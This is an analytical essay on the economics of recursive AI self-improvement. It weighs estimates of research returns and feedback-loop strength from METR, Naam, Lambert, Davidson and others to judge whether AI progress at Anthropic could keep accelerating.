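If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improve, progress could continue at the new speed for years. It could also slow down again once Anthropic's researchers have used up the improvements that AI made easy to reach. Or it could keep accelerating, if each better model speeds up work on its successor.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the last outcome self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Automating research isn't enough to cause it, though I. J. Good predicted it would be. Even with agents doing all of a company's research, progress could slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the one before.

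### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues showed that this problem is common. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Steady improvement in farming and other industries also took more and more research. Estimates for AI algorithms, including those of Eth and Davidson, suggest that they too become harder to improve as they get better.

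Unlike a better variety of wheat, a better AI model can help build its successor. Progress speeds up if AI's ability to do the research grows faster than the research gets harder, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

Returns to research, written r, measure how quickly further progress gets harder. If software becomes twice as efficient each time a company doubles its cumulative research effort, r is 1. If it becomes four times as efficient, which is two doublings, r is 2.

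### Fully automated research on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson considered a company whose AI does all of its research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the company has spent 100 units of research effort so far and r is 1.2. To double its software efficiency, it has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, which takes 78 more units. The next doubling takes another 139 units, 1.78 times as much work. But the software is now twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many agents and do the work twice as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 1.78 / 2, or 0.89 times as long as the first. In general,

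time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months, an invented figure.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 1.7 years |

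Values of r slightly above and slightly below 1 eventually lead to very different results, but the difference is small at first. If r is 1.2, the second doubling comes only about three weeks sooner than if r is 1.

Automation can still bring a large one-time gain if r is below 1. Suppose it cuts the time for a doubling from six months to one. At an r of 0.7, the next six doublings take 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4, 3.3 and 4.4 months, and by the seventh the company is back to its old pace. Those six doublings take 14 months in total, instead of the three years they would have taken without automation. Someone who saw only the first few months could easily mistake them for the start of an explosion.

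The formula assumes that twice as many agents get twice as much done. A parallelization penalty of 0.5 would change the 0.89 to 0.94, so progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. Trammell's ceiling on parallel work could stop the acceleration. A shortage of compute for experiments is more serious. By Greenblatt's formula, if experiments keep needing as much compute as they do now, doubling the agents raises research effort by only 52%. In that case r, measured against research effort of all kinds, would have to be above 1.67 for progress to accelerate. Davidson expects compute to limit progress much less than this in the early stages.

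The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also hold compute fixed. They suggest that in the year after full automation, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it had recently been and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major paradigm shift. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers.

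### Estimating r

Forecasters, including Eth and Davidson, estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Davidson's median guess is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.25. The three cases in his retraining spreadsheet correspond to r values of 1.3, 1.5 and 3.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an r of 1, based on a 2024 estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while the staff of AI companies and the supply of chips each also grew roughly threefold. But estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, with one at 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the frontier and another at 10 times a year for all stages of training. With the same growth in inputs, these imply an r of 0.83 and 2.1, respectively.

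Even perfect records of the past might not give the right r for fixed hardware, because hardware was growing the whole time. Many algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until the company has enough training compute to use it, so software progress stalls soon after hardware stops growing. A more hopeful possibility is that researchers found methods that suit large runs because they expected larger runs, and might have found others if they had expected to keep the same chips.

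An r of 1.25 is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out 0.8.

### How strong the feedback is now

Agents don't yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, estimates how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. At an r of 1, progress speeds up by itself only if each doubling of software efficiency more than doubles research effort. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15% to reach that threshold.

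For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point. This calculation combines Opus 4.8's index score with a survey result for Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour on the same compute gives 2.3 times the research effort, or about 5% per point.

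The paper concludes that feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a much larger gain from the latest few. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. The threshold is also uncertain. If r is 2.1, it falls to 7% per point, which is below the 9%, but if r is 0.83, it rises to 18%. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

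Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Let L be the strength of the loop, with 1 as the level at which it sustains itself. A gain from outside, such as newly hired researchers, leads to a further gain L times as large, then another L² times as large, and so on. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rate, the loop eventually multiplies the rate of software progress by

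1 + L + L² + … = 1 / (1 − L)

With gains of 9% per point and a threshold of 15%, L is 0.6 and software improves 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. The rate then stays at that level, and falls again if the outside inputs stop growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar quantity and compares it to the reproduction number of a disease, the number of people each patient infects. The paper points out that progress can be fast while its quantity is below 1, and that the quantity can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up.

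This calculation leaves out another feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for chips and data for the next ones. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so, but it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Naam's estimate

Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which puts L between 0.1 and 0.2. With the paper's other inputs, each index point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

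Much of the gap between Naam and the paper comes from how they measure the benefit of AI. The 9% is meant to be generous and relies on Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. Naam gives more weight to OpenAI's records of what its agents achieve in everyday research, where results have improved much more slowly than benchmark scores. Those records are better evidence of what agents can do by themselves than a staff survey is, but they could miss much of what AI adds when people direct it closely, which is how most of the speed-up at Anthropic seems to have happened.

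Naam also argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Training compute and research staff have been growing several-fold a year, which can't continue forever. If their growth slows, a stronger feedback loop might only offset the slowdown. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

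### Friction and easy improvements

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects the self-improvement loop to weaken as it runs. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says recursive self-improvement requires that models keep improving themselves, that each improvement be larger than the last, and that no added friction wear the process down. He thinks friction will break all three conditions, and that more agents and compute bring more repetition and waste.

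Lambert's best argument is that automated research is narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss or raise a single score, but a model that predicts text more accurately isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers get many improvements to work together in one model. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at something else. If agents speed up only the easy part, the hard part limits how much the whole loop can speed up, as in Amdahl's law.

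He also predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but whether it does depends on the scale. If a series of models gains a steady 15 points a year on Epoch's index, its progress forms a straight line, even though each year's gain is worth about as much as ten times the training compute. Most people would already consider that very fast.

*An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a simple account of why agents might soon run short of improvements to find. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer explains the model with a robot and a person picking apples from two trees. Each has picked four apples, but the robot isn't ready to replace the person, because it can reach only the low branches and the person has picked from higher up. As of March 2026, an agent could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about a week of a professional's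 work. Running it twice didn't give two weeks' worth, because most of the easy improvements, which the low apples represent, had already been found.

The model separates the effect of more agents from the effect of better ones. Ten robots that can each reach two metres will clear that height faster than one, but none of them can reach the third metre. Now suppose the company uses what it picks to build a taller robot. If the first harvest adds one metre of reach, the next half a metre, the next a quarter, and so on, no robot will ever get above four metres. If each harvest adds at least as much reach as the one before, there is no such limit.

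Agents' reach has been growing quickly, so how far they got in a week in March is weak evidence of what they could find by November. New methods can also create more easy improvements to find, as large-scale reinforcement learning did for reasoning models. And people working with agents can find harder improvements than agents can alone. The model describes how far an agent gets but doesn't identify what stops it. Iyer takes it as a sign that AI lacks research taste, but poor execution or too little compute could have the same effect.

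### Forecasts after METR's assessment

In August 2025, METR reported a pilot survey about whether effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR's November assessment found a smaller acceleration, at one company and on a different measure, but years before most people had expected a large one.

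Zvi notes that a roughly twofold speed-up has come several months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He also lists ways this could be wrong, including new bottlenecks and smaller effects than people expect. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

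The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A straight line through those points reaches 90% around November 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it by about February 2027. Both curves forecast when research will be automated. Progress after that would still depend on r, and the automation index contains no information about r.

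According to Linch's *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thinks AI has sped up the research work itself about tenfold, as if every Anthropic researcher did ten days' work each day. The overall pace of progress only doubled because AI doesn't directly supply more chips or data, and because research has steeply diminishing returns.

Linch argues that superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling in the pace of progress was a one-time jump. Linch sees no strong reason to expect only one jump, and thinks companies may soon see progress at 4 times the old pace and then 8 times, which would make 2027 increasingly plausible. But if a tenfold gain in research speed only doubles the pace, that suggests further doublings would be hard. If the same relationship holds, reaching 4 times the old pace takes a hundredfold gain and 8 times takes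 a thousandfold gain. Greenblatt's formula requires smaller gains, about 3, 10 and 32 times for 2, 4 and 8 times the pace, but it also implies that AI's contribution so far is much smaller than tenfold. A high estimate of how much AI helps researchers therefore doesn't make a runaway loop more likely unless that help is also growing very quickly.

Progress may be accelerating. In Anthropic's polls, the average answer doubled within a few months. Those polls are weak evidence of the size of the gain, but somewhat better evidence of its direction.

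### What the doubled rate changes

METR's result mainly changes the estimate of how much improvements in models add to research. METR's best guess is that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software efficiency was tripling and training compute was growing fivefold each year before this speedup, software supplied about 40% of progress. If the whole speedup comes from better software, software would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. Setting 1/(1 − L) equal to 2.7 gives an L of about 0.63.

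That is close to the 0.6 from Cunningham's calculation and three to six times Naam's figure. If METR is right, the loop needs to be about 1.6 times stronger to sustain itself, rather than the 5 to 10 times implied by Naam's figure. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. There are still none, but it is now harder to argue that progress hasn't sped up at all.

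The estimate of 0.63 could be too low or too high. The formula gives the rate that progress eventually settles at, and Anthropic may not have reached it yet, in which case the loop is stronger than the estimate implies. The loop is weaker if new training methods or faster growth in research compute caused more of the speed-up than METR thinks. A loop with L above 1 would also have doubled the rate of progress at some point, and a year of noisy scores isn't enough to distinguish it from one that is about to level off.

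METR's result leaves r almost as uncertain as before. Software may be improving faster, but estimating r also requires knowing how fast research effort grew, and Anthropic hasn't published that. The usual method also assumes that software improves at a steady rate, which may no longer be true at Anthropic. The result doesn't change the estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 index points, because that estimate comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute.

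It also doesn't address Naam's point that everyday research is harder than benchmarks, because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could get better at improving its own software faster and faster while its usefulness in messier work rises no faster than before.
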